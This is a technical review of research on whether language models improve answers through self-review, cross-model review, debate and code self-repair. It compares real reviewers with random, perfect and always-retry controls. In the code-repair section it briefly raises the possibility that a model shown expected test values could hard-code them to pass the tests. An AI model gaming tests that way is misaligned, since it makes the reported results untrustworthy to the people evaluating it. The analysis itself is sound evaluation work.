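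Failed repairs are common elsewhere too. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied debate between models and models revising their own work. Across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, between 53% and 94% of changed answers were wrong. Accuracy can still rise, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower it. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, but accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. The useful repair rate is therefore R in the formulas above, the share of all returned wrong answers that become right.

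### Critiques that the generator ignored

Self-review rejected 18 right answers, but the generator changed only three of them to wrong ones. In the other 15 cases, it kept its answer after receiving the critique. One of the three was for a counting problem whose answer is 17. The reviewer used the nine-point circle, a standard construction in triangle geometry, to argue that the number had to be smaller, and the generator changed its answer to 7.

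Tanveer calls this reluctance "revision inertia" and warns that it can make a bad reviewer look safe. If the generator had given up all 18 right answers and nothing else had changed, the loop would have scored 43%, well below the score without review.

The generator was in effect a second reviewer, because it changed 78% of the wrong answers that self-review sent back but only 17% of the right ones. This 61-point gap is larger than the reviewer's own targeting. Part of it may be instability, since a model that is unsure of an answer often gives a different one when asked again. Right answers sent back by a random reviewer would probably get much of the same protection, so a low damage rate in a comparison with no review is weak evidence about the reviewer.

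Inertia also blocks good advice. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 4,181 Omni-MATH problems, using OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b in every role. In one design, a planner, a solver and a reviewer work in sequence. In the other, three copies of the model discuss a shared answer and must all approve it before submission.

| | Sequence with a reviewer | Open discussion |
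|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86% | 64% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 34% | 94% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | 5% | 29% |
| Right answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The system with the more precise reviewer was less accurate. The two designs differ in much besides how they handle critiques, so the table doesn't prove that uptake caused the gap. The researchers also tried two changes within the sequential design. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique backfired, as useful critiques then changed the answer only 18% of the time and accuracy fell to 82.5%. Placing the critique directly in the solver's working context raised accuracy to 86.3%, although useful critiques changed the answer less often than in the original design (23%). Differences in uptake evidently don't fully explain the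 differences in accuracy.

Inertia also shrinks a reviewer's lead over a random reviewer, because that lead is proportional to R + D. If the generator acts on half as many critiques of both right and wrong answers, the lead halves, even though the reviewer's verdicts are just as good.

### Reconstructing the random and perfect reviewers

None of Tanveer's four arms lets the generator try again without a real reviewer. Yang and colleagues included such an arm, in which a single model retries after an outside evaluator rejects its submission. Retrying raised accuracy from 56.8% to 78.8%, so 22.0 of the 28.4 points that the sequential design gained over one attempt could be achieved without any review before submission. The other 6.4 points can't be attributed to the reviewer alone, because the sequential design generated about eight times as many tokens as the single model.

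Tanveer's loop had no evaluator to decide when to retry, so its extra attempts probably helped less. The published counts are detailed enough to estimate how much less. The scores below are reconstructed from those counts with the one-revision formulas, and nobody has run these control arms. The calculation assumes that the errors a reviewer missed are as easy to fix as the ones it caught, that the right answers it accepted are as easily damaged as those it rejected, and that every control's critiques are as useful as the real reviewer's.

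For self-review, R is 9/41 and D is 3/18. A random reviewer that also rejects 59% of answers would send back about 28.3 wrong answers and 30.7 right ones. This would repair 6.2 wrong answers and damage 5.1 right ones, for a score of 53.1%. A perfect reviewer would send back only the 48 wrong answers, which would lead to 10.5 repairs and a score of 62.5%.

The cross-family reviewer has an R of 12/27, but its D is unknown, because it rejected only one right answer and the generator returned that one unchanged. A random reviewer rejecting 28% of answers would score 58.0% if D were zero and 55.5% if D were 17%, as in self-review. D could be even higher, since the generator followed this reviewer's critiques more often and might have followed its false ones too. If a third of wrongly rejected answers became wrong, the random reviewer would score 53.1%.

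| | Self-review's critiques | Cross-family critiques |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 52% | 52% |
| Rate-matched random (reconstructed) | 53.1% | 55.5–58.0% |
| Always-retry (reconstructed) | 53.9% | 64.7–73.3% |
| Real reviewer | 58% | 64% |
| Perfect reviewer (reconstructed) | 62.5% | 73.3% |

Revising answers at random would have produced about one of self-review's six points and between 3.5 and 6 of the cross-family reviewer's 12. The rest came from choosing which answers to send back, which added 4.9 points for self-review and 6.0 to 8.5 for the cross-family reviewer. The cross-family reviewer scored higher but achieved a smaller share of its available gain, 39% to 48% compared with 52% for self-review.

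The always-retry row is less favorable to the cross-family reviewer. If its critiques damage fewer than about 18% of the right answers they reach, sending back every answer would score higher than following its verdicts. The reviewer accepted 21 of the 48 wrong answers, and each of those lost a good chance of being fixed, because its critiques have such a high repair rate. Self-review, by contrast, clearly beats always-retry in the reconstruction, because its critiques are weaker and revising every answer gains almost nothing.

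The cross-family reviewer scored 64%, higher than the 62.5% reconstructed for a perfect reviewer in self-review. This is possible because the reconstruction assumes self-review's critiques, which repaired only 9 of the 41 wrong answers they reached (22%), while the cross-family reviewer's critiques repaired 44%. Better verdicts alone would therefore not be expected to raise self-review to the cross-family reviewer's score. However, the 62.5% is uncertain because it rests on only nine repairs. The 95% confidence interval for the repair rate is 12% to 37%, which puts the perfect reviewer's score between 58% and 70%.

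The assumption about missed errors matters more for the cross-family reviewer, which missed 21 wrong answers, than for self-review, which missed seven. If no missed error can be repaired, the perfect-reviewer scores fall to 64% and 61%, and the cross-family reviewer is already at its ceiling. The true scores are probably somewhere between this extreme and the original assumption. Errors that a reviewer overlooks are likely to be harder to explain to the generator, but some answers passed only because their reviews were cut off before a verdict, and some of those may have been easy to fix.

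### Did the second reviewer supply the answer?

A repair rate twice as high could mean that the cross-family reviewer explained mistakes better, or that it solved the problem itself and told the generator the result. Tanveer gives no score for gpt-oss-20b working alone on these 100 problems.

The cross-family reviewer was probably doing a good deal of mathematics of its own. To stay within the rate limit, Tanveer showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each answer, so a reviewer of a long solution would have had to redo the early steps rather than check them. The original answer took only 668 tokens, but the cross-family loop added 2,844 per problem, against 1,539 for self-review, even though it made fewer than half as many revisions.

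According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-20b solves 37% of the 2025 AIME problems without tools at low reasoning effort, 72% at medium and 92% at high. It uses more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem on average, which would not fit easily within Tanveer's rate limit of 8,000 tokens per minute. Its score under that limit is therefore hard to guess.

The single false rejection is evidence on the other side. A reviewer that solves the problem and rejects any answer that differs from its own will reject a right answer whenever its own is wrong. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) tested critics that saw a problem and a proposed value but none of the working, so they had to solve the problem themselves. Even when GPT-5.4 refuted a value with high confidence, it was right only 78% of the time. Tanveer's cross-family reviewer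 was right in 27 of 28 rejections. It may have solved nearly all the problems that the generator solved, or it may have rejected answers only when it found a definite error.

Scoring the reviewer as a solver would help to settle the question. The experimenter would give it the same 100 problems, without the generator's answers and with the same token limit, and grade its solutions. If it scores 64% or more, a developer could drop the generator and use the reviewer alone. If a reviewer rejects every answer that differs from its own, and the generator copies the reviewer's answer after each rejection, the loop always outputs the reviewer's answer. The loop's score then equals the reviewer's solo score, and the generator contributes nothing.

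A solo score below 64% wouldn't rule out copying on the 12 repaired problems. The experimenter should also check whether the reviewer solves those problems alone and whether the right number appears in the critique. Reviewers sometimes supply an answer. In one exchange that Yang and colleagues reproduce, the reviewer writes out a corrected final answer, but the pipeline submits the old one. In another, from Tanveer's self-review arm, the critique includes an unexplained formula for placing bishops on a chessboard, which gives 42 instead of the correct 38.

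*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a further control that hides the answer. It gave a feedback model the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, and had it advise another model for up to ten rounds. A filter masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the advice. Only wrong answers went back, so the feedback model acted as a perfect reviewer giving different kinds of critique. On the 2024 AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with detailed feedback, 26.7 percentage points (eight of 30 problems) more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. The verdicts were perfect in both conditions.

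Masking the final answer only partly keeps the feedback from giving it away, because the intermediate steps remain and may leave the model little more than the last line to work out. Even so, every model that Jiang and colleagues tested levelled off below the score it would have reached by using all of the feedback. On the AIME, the best models were still 15 to 25 points below that score after ten rounds.

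### How many problems a rerun would need

One comparison with a random reviewer needs no new data. A random reviewer that rejected 59 of the 100 answers, as self-review did, would reject about 31 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Self-review rejected 18. A random reviewer that rejected 28 answers, as the cross-family reviewer did, would reject about 15 right ones on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The cross-family reviewer rejected one. Both reviewers' verdicts are therefore far from random, although some of the difference could come from recognizing hard problems.

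Showing that the better verdicts raise the final score is harder. Most verdicts don't change whether the final answer is right, and a paired test uses only the problems that one arm gets right and the other gets wrong. For example, *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring* tests a method that monitors a small model's reasoning and regenerates passages when the monitor raises an alarm. Over 1,500 Omni-MATH runs, the method got 249 right, a matched random control 254 and the unmodified model 250. The method and the unmodified model differed on only five runs, too few for a significant result in either direction.

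If Tanveer's repair and damage rates are accurate, a rerun would need the following numbers of problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the reviewer's lead over a random one at the 5% level:

| Design | Self-review | Cross-family |
|---|---|---|
| Each arm generates its own revisions | about 670 | 200–320 |
| Both arms share one stored revision per answer | about 300 | 155–240 |
| Every answer revised once, random score calculated | about 140 | 80–140 |

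Separate revisions add noise because the arms can differ by luck even where both reviewers reject the same answer. Sharing one revision removes that noise. In the last design, the reviewer criticizes every answer and the generator revises each one, which also removes the luck of the random draw but requires more revisions per problem.

All these numbers exceed or roughly match Tanveer's 100 problems. The number needed may be even higher, because effects estimated from 9 and 12 repairs are often overestimates. Tanveer relied on free access to the models, and provider limits restricted the sample. Enough problems exist for a larger sample, since the study by Yang and colleagues included 4,181.

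### When the reviewer's choice is final

The generator in Tanveer's loop could ignore a bad critique, but Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, studied reviewers whose recommendations take effect directly. Each task offers seven policies and sets two duties. The first is to keep one protected party's loss below a limit, and the second is to choose, among the policies that do so, the one with the lowest total loss for everyone. Ali planted the first proposal, which was the best policy in 96 cases, violated the limit in 96, and met the limit but was not the best in another 96.

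As reviewers, the open-weight models Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B each kept 11 of the 96 right proposals and replaced the other 85 with a worse policy. Ali did not run a random reviewer, but one that picked among the seven policies at random would keep about 14 of the 96, so the two models protected right proposals no better than chance.

The errors were probably systematic rather than random. When the same models made their own proposals, they usually chose the policy the protected party liked best and neglected everyone else. A reviewer with that habit will satisfy the first duty and replace a good compromise.

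Ali's remedy is an evidence gate, a program that allows a replacement only if the reviewer correctly documents that the proposal breaks the limit and the replacement doesn't. The gate protected all 96 right proposals by construction, without losing any exact repairs of violations. It also blocked every improvement to acceptable proposals, but this hardly mattered here because the reviewers found the best policy in only two and six of those cases. The reviewers were much better at such improvements in a second set of tasks, on choosing public projects. In those tasks, the gate lowered the share of acceptable proposals replaced with the best choice by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 87.5 for Mistral.

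Ali then explicitly let the reviewers retain the proposal, replace it or escalate the case. Qwen retained all 48 right proposals, but also 19 of 48 violations. Mistral replaced all 48 right proposals with worse ones, along with 46 of 48 acceptable ones. It was therefore close to an always-retry arm, and a random reviewer with the same rejection rate would have rejected nearly the same cases.

Planted proposals are right more often than the models' own, so they overstate how often review has a right answer to spoil. When the models wrote their own first proposals for the 96 policy tasks, Qwen chose the best policy in eight and Mistral in four. Without the gate, Qwen's review then corrected two wrong proposals and made seven of the eight right ones wrong, while Mistral's corrected six and made all four right ones wrong.

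## GPT-4 checking its own answers, and what later models changed

In 2023, several research groups reported that language models could improve their answers by criticizing and rewriting them, without a second model. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran some of these methods and found that the improvement depended on access to the correct answers. Two of the methods, RCI and Reflexion, had checked each answer against the correct one to decide when to stop revising.

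### True answers in the stopping rule

In these methods, the model answers a question, critiques its answer, and then answers again using the critique. Before each round, a program compares the current answer with the true label and ends the loop if they match. The model therefore never revises a correct answer, so its score can't fall. The program acts as a perfect reviewer, and the score measures how well the model revises after something else has identified its wrong answers.

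Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of this loop, first with the labels and then without them. They used school math problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA).

| | First answer | With true labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
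| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Without labels, every answer goes through both rounds, as in an always-retry arm, although the model may repeat its earlier answer. All six gains become losses, but some of the losses are too small to mean much. For example, GPT-3.5's drop of 1.2 points on GSM8K is close to the normal variation between runs, since a slightly older version of the model had a standard deviation of 0.9 points over nine runs.

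The drop on CommonSenseQA is far too large for that explanation. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 38.1% after one round of review, so it must have changed about half of its right answers to wrong ones, or more if it also corrected some wrong answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, and that asking the model to review its answer makes it more likely to choose one of them.

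The prompt's wording may also matter. On GSM8K, the prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, which is reasonable when the answer key has already shown the answer to be wrong, but misleading when three answers in four are right. Huang and colleagues therefore tried more neutral prompts on two other models. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's went from 91.5% to between 90% and 91%, a difference of at most three questions in 200, which is better described as no gain than as harm.

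GPT-4's high accuracy on GSM8K made a gain from checking its own answers unlikely. By the break-even rule given earlier, a model that is right 95.5% of the time must repair wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it damages right ones. The fall to 89% shows that GPT-4 damaged too many right answers to break even, but it is weak evidence of how often GPT-4 could fix a wrong one.

### Random guessing with the answer key

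In the first version of the paper, Huang and colleagues used a control to measure how much the true labels alone improve accuracy. They kept the true label in the stopping rule but replaced the model's revisions with random guesses. If the first answer to a five-option CommonSenseQA question is wrong, the control picks randomly from the other four options, and if that guess is also wrong, it picks from the remaining three.

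Two guesses among four options include the right one half the time, so this procedure corrects half of all wrong answers. It raises GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with 89.7% for the model's own revisions. It raises GPT-4's score from 82% to 91%, compared with 85.5% for that model's own revisions. With four guesses, both scores reach 100%.

This control is the reverse of the random reviewer, with perfect decisions about when to revise and random guesses as the revisions. GPT-3.5 revised slightly better than the guesser, and GPT-4 revised much worse. GPT-4's own revisions fixed seven of its 36 wrong answers, while the guesser would fix 18 on average. The guesser never picks the same option twice, but GPT-4 probably repeated many of its wrong answers.

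Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, used the random guesser as a baseline and kept the reviewer separate from the model that revises. They trained two small models to write a critique and a correction, then let different reviewers decide when to use them. One reviewer was the true label, which they labeled an upper bound. When GPT-4 decided, the trained models outperformed the original ones by an average of 14.6%, but they struggled when a small model judged its own answers. The small model wrote the critiques in every case, so GPT-4 could not pass on a solution in its comments, as the cross-family reviewer in Tanveer's experiment might have done.

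### Extra answers and better instructions

Huang and colleagues found two other sources of apparent self-correction that have nothing to do with labels. One is the number of answers. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticize one another's answers. The original study compared three debating copies with a majority vote over three answers, but the debate generates more answers with every round. On the full GSM8K test set, Huang and colleagues got these scores from GPT-3.5:

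| Answers generated | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate beats a single answer, which scored 76.7%, and narrowly beats a vote over three answers. But a vote over as many answers as debate uses does better than debate, so the criticism added nothing beyond the benefit of generating more answers.

Self-correction can also appear to help because the first prompt leaves out an instruction. In one Self-Refine task, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback step pointed out any that were missing. In a rerun with GPT-3.5, self-correction raised the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1%. Huang and colleagues then stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt. A single answer now included 81.8% of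 the concepts, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. Comparison with a random or perfect reviewer would not have exposed the problem, because both controls leave the first prompt unchanged.

### Puzzles that a program can check

An answer key is no use in practice, because anyone who has it doesn't need the model. For some tasks, though, a program can tell whether an answer is right without knowing any answer in advance. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on four such tasks, with 100 problems each:

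- In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it assigns a limited number of colours to points so that no two connected points share one.
- In Blocksworld, it plans a series of moves to rearrange blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning task with the names of the objects and actions disguised.

All four have many possible answers, so crossing out a few wrong ones doesn't give the solution away as it does in a multiple-choice test.

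In the full loop, GPT-4 reviewed its own answer and tried again after each rejection, for up to 15 rounds, with all its earlier attempts and critiques in the prompt. Stechly and colleagues then replaced the reviewer with a program that is never wrong, and cut its critique in stages from a list of every error, to the first error, to a bare statement that the answer was wrong. Finally, they removed the feedback and history and resent the original prompt until the program accepted an answer. The score in this last setup is pass@k, because each attempt is fresh and the reviewer is perfect.

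| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 reviews itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program lists all errors | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Program gives first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Program says only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts, program checks | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
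| Up to 25 fresh attempts, program checks | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Majority vote over 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, 15 fresh attempts do about as well as any form of critique. In Game of 24, fresh attempts gain 23 points and the first-error critique gains 33, but with only 100 problems the difference could be chance. Fresh attempts also use far fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each round. At 25 attempts, they beat every form of critique on three of the four tasks.

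Blocksworld is an exception to Stechly and colleagues' claim that the three levels of feedback differ very little. Naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, far more than chance would explain, and even 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%. The program's message identifies the first move that can't be carried out and the condition it violates, which may be easier to act on than a message that an expression equals 18.

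On the other three tasks, the critique accounts for little of the improvement. Most of it comes from combining extra attempts with a perfect checker. Extra attempts are not enough without the checker, since a majority vote over 15 answers scores about the same as one answer. Comparing only the first row with the fourth would have suggested a large benefit from detailed feedback.

Stechly and colleagues also compared Tree of Thoughts, which asks a model for intermediate steps and searches through them, with this baseline. Its developers reported that it solved 74% of the same Game of 24 problems, for the price of about 150 ordinary attempts with written reasoning. GPT-4 solved 70% with 150 direct attempts and a program to check them.

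### GPT-4's errors as a reviewer

Stechly and colleagues measured GPT-4's verdicts separately, on a mixture of right answers, deliberately spoiled ones, random ones and GPT-4's own. They also tested prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict. The targeting column below is calculated from their error rates.

| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Targeting | Score of the full loop |
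|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% | 69 points | 3% |
| – with reasoning | 4.3% | 0.2% | 96 points | 32% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% | −2 points | 2% |
| – with reasoning | 60.2% | 10.7% | 29 points | 0% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% | 66 points | 55% |
| – with reasoning | 23.9% | 7.6% | 69 points | 53% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% | 2 points | 0% |
| – with reasoning | 72.8% | 3.2% | 24 points | 5% |

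In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 without reasoning was close to a random reviewer that rejects nearly everything. Its verdicts were still correct 72% of the time in graph colouring and 80% in Mystery Blocksworld, because most of the test answers were wrong. A program that rejected every graph-colouring answer would have been correct 76% of the time.

Stechly and colleagues attribute the low scores largely to false rejections, but these can't explain the whole fall from 16% to 2% in graph colouring. If each rejection had led to a fresh attempt as good as the first, the score after 15 attempts would have been about 13%, by the formula given earlier. The later answers must have been much worse than the first. By then the prompt contained many rejected answers, some of them correct, along with GPT-4's objections, which were often fictitious. In reviews of 100 correct colourings,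 GPT-4 invented a connection between two points in 72 cases and gave a point the wrong colour in 29.

A better reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee a better loop. Reasoning raised targeting in graph colouring by 31 points, but the loop's score still fell to zero. In Game of 24, reasoning made GPT-4 almost as good a reviewer as the checking program, and the loop reached 32%, against 38% with the program. This improvement required 17 times as many output tokens for checking.

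The Game of 24 results also show why a reviewer should be tested on the kind of answers it will review. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 69 points on targeting, yet the loop did worse than a single answer. In a separate breakdown, GPT-4 correctly judged 95.5% of random expressions but only 71% of those it had written itself. Its own mistakes probably look more like solutions than incorrect random expressions do.

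### Verifier gain in 37 models

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving problems, across several kinds of task that included multiple-choice questions and programming. Arguments for self-review often assume that checking an answer is easier than finding it.

Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of self-review with review by other models, using 37 open-weight models and nine benchmarks. Their main measure is verifier gain, the reviewer's precision minus the generator's accuracy. It is zero for a random reviewer, so it estimates how much a real reviewer would beat a random one if the generator could make unlimited new attempts.

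Lu and colleagues checked the estimate against real retries. They used the three smallest models from each of four families and tested all 144 generator-reviewer pairs, including those in which a model reviewed its own answers. The generator had up to ten fresh attempts at each problem, and the loop kept the last answer if the reviewer accepted none. Verifier gain correlated with the actual improvement, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three, as expected of a measure that assumes unlimited attempts.

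A developer can therefore use verifier gain to rank pairs of models after a single round of reviews. But a correlation doesn't show that the loop achieves the predicted gain. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, verifier gain would have predicted an improvement of 19 points, but eight attempts produced an improvement of less than eight points. The largest model in the retry test had only 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

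Across the 21 post-trained models, verifier gains were smallest when a model reviewed its own answers, slightly larger when the reviewer was another model from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. More accurate models did not gain more from reviewing their own answers. They accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Reviewers also accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions resembled their own.

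Part of the gap in verifier gain could arise without any bias towards familiar reasoning. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. Its verifier gain is 25 points when the generator is right half the time, but only 6 points when the generator is right 90% of the time. A strong model that reviews itself always has a strong generator, while its cross-family average includes weak ones. The false acceptance rates are better evidence of bias because they don't depend directly on the generator's accuracy, though a strong generator's remaining mistakes may be harder for any reviewer to spot. The cleanest test is to give several reviewers the same answers, as Tanveer did. In that small experiment, self-review and cross-family review had nearly equal targeting.

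Another explanation, from Lu and colleagues, is that self-review adds little in newer models because they already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. The explanation is plausible, though a keyword search can't show whether the checking caught any mistakes.

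Gains were also larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than in tests of factual knowledge. A reader can check a completed Sudoku grid using the rules, but checking a fact usually requires knowing it.

### Self-correction on checkable tasks in 2026

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026) reported clear gains from self-correction without labels or outside feedback. In the task whose answers are easiest to check, the model has to find true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. It can test its answer by substituting the values, much as GPT-4 could have tested a colouring by going through the connections.

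Self-correction eliminated an average of 66% of the errors on this task across five models. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, as it corrected half of its wrong answers and changed 6% of its right ones to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no right answers to wrong. These models spoiled a far smaller share of their right answers than GPT-4 did in graph colouring, although the tasks differ and no one has run both sets of models on the same problems.

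On the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 11% to 13.5% after reviewing its answers, an increase that was not statistically significant. It changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12% of its wrong answers. The score still rose because so few of its original answers were right. A blind guess among ten options is right 10% of the time, so replacing answers at random might have done nearly as well. The random guesser that Huang and colleagues used would be a useful control here.

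Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate each subtask of a broad reasoning benchmark for how easily a solver could check an answer. The more checkable subtasks tended to show larger gains (rank correlation 0.65). In the word game Codenames, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Its decisions about when to revise were therefore almost the same as those of an always-retry arm.

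Stav and colleagues compare self-correction only with a single answer, and acknowledge that they did not examine repeated sampling or majority votes. On the logical formulas, a natural comparison is two fresh attempts with a short program that checks the first. This requires the same two model calls as their self-correction loop. The last column gives the highest score this method could reach, calculated from the first-answer accuracy by assuming that the second attempt is as accurate on average as the first.

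| | First answer | After self-correction | Two fresh attempts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 99.9% |

The fresh attempts would reach these limits only if every formula were equally hard and the attempts were independent, so their real scores would be lower. Mistral Large beat its limit by almost eight points, which suggests that its second pass was better than another attempt of the same quality as the first. Seeing the first answer may have helped, or the model may have reasoned for longer the second time. The other four models scored too close to their limits to show whether self-correction would beat a second attempt combined with a checking program.

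## Code repair compared with simply trying again

In self-repair, a coding system shows a model its own failed program and the error message, and asks for a corrected version. The alternative is to ask the model to try again from scratch. Tests can check the resulting program either way, so researchers can compare self-repair with fresh attempts, a comparison that Stav and colleagues left out of their study of self-correction.

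Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared self-repair with an equal number of fresh attempts, counting each repaired program as an attempt. On a set of programming puzzles, GPT-4's pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh attempts when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, but 0.97 times that of 22 fresh attempts when it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times. Repairs worked more often when people explained the bugs (52.6%) than when GPT-4 did (33.3%), which suggests that diagnosis was the weak point.

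### Four ways to retry a failed program

Verma took the repair prompt apart to see which piece of it helps. Three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (1.5B, 3B and 7B), each wrote one program for each of the 378 tasks in MBPP+, a collection of short Python problems with extensive tests. For every failed program, the model then had up to eight retries under each of four conditions:

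- **Fresh attempt:** the original prompt, with nothing added.
- **Failure notice:** the prompt, the failed program and a statement that it was incorrect. This is placebo feedback.
- **Test output:** the prompt, the failed program, an input on which it failed, the expected value and the value it returned.
- **Reflection:** the same as test output, plus an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting.

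Comparing a fresh attempt with a retry after a failure notice shows how seeing its failed program affects the model's next attempt. Replacing the notice with test output adds diagnostic information, and reflection adds a written diagnosis.

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Fresh attempts | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failure notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
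| Test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |
| *Output tokens, in thousands* | | | |
| Fresh attempts | 63 | 76 | 49 |
| Failure notice | 90 | 89 | 59 |
| Test output | 129 | 84 | 55 |
| Reflection | 345 | 284 | 122 |

At 1.5B, retries with test output scored 6.1 points lower than fresh attempts without any feedback. Fresh attempts gained 18.3 points over the first answer alone. Retries with test output gained 12.2 points, which would look like a clear success for self-repair if they were compared only with the first answer. Of the 164 tasks that the model failed at first, it solved 69 with fresh attempts and 46 with test output.

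Calculated from the counts, the separate 95% intervals for those two pass rates are about 70–79% and 64–73%. They overlap, but a paired test is more sensitive because every condition started from the same failed programs. Verma gives p = 0.006 for the 6.1-point loss, which corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 points. At 3B, the failure notice lowered the pass rate by 6.9 points (p < 0.001), while the loss with reflection was not significant. At 7B, no condition differed significantly from fresh attempts.

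The test output added 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points over the failure notice at the three sizes, and none of these differences is significant. The output included inputs and expected values from the tests used for scoring, so a model could in principle have written a program that returned those expected values. Any such cheating would have raised the test-output condition's score, but that condition still didn't beat fresh attempts.

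Fresh attempts also used the fewest output tokens at every model size, partly because they succeeded sooner and the loop stops at the first success. Reflection used between 2.5 and 5.5 times as many, while repair with test output used only about a tenth more at 3B and 7B. These counts leave out input tokens, which would widen the gap because the other prompts contain the failed program.

Every condition stops as soon as a program passes the real tests, which also decide the score. The reviewer is therefore perfect in all four conditions, which differ only in the message that comes with a rejection. The experiment can't show whether a model would make a good reviewer, or whether fresh attempts would help without tests.

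### Do models copy their own mistakes?

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring: a model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits when it needs a different approach. Verma compared the text of consecutive attempts and found that 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt when the model saw its failed program, compared with 2–14% of fresh attempts. At those rates, eight retries produce only about three to five substantially new programs, so copying would lower the score by wasting attempts.

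Some of the other results fit this explanation. Reflection reduced copying, and at 3B and 7B it scored highest of the three conditions that showed the failed program. Adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt made no measurable difference, so extra code alone is probably not enough to cause the harm. However, those examples were also correct, so they differed from a failed attempt in more than one way. Test output led to slightly more copying than the failure notice but didn't score lower, so copying doesn't explain all the differences.

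Verma repeated the experiment with an uncompressed version of the 1.5B model and with two models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder. Models with better first answers lost less from the failure notice, with a correlation of 0.96 across the six configurations. Verma concludes that the loss depends on how bad the first attempt tends to be. But a model that fails more tasks at first also retries more of them, so its loss in percentage points will be larger even if the notice harms each retry equally. The last column corrects for this by dividing the loss by the number of failed first programs.

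| | First answer correct | Loss from failure notice, in points | Tasks lost per 100 first failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17 |
| Qwen 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14 |
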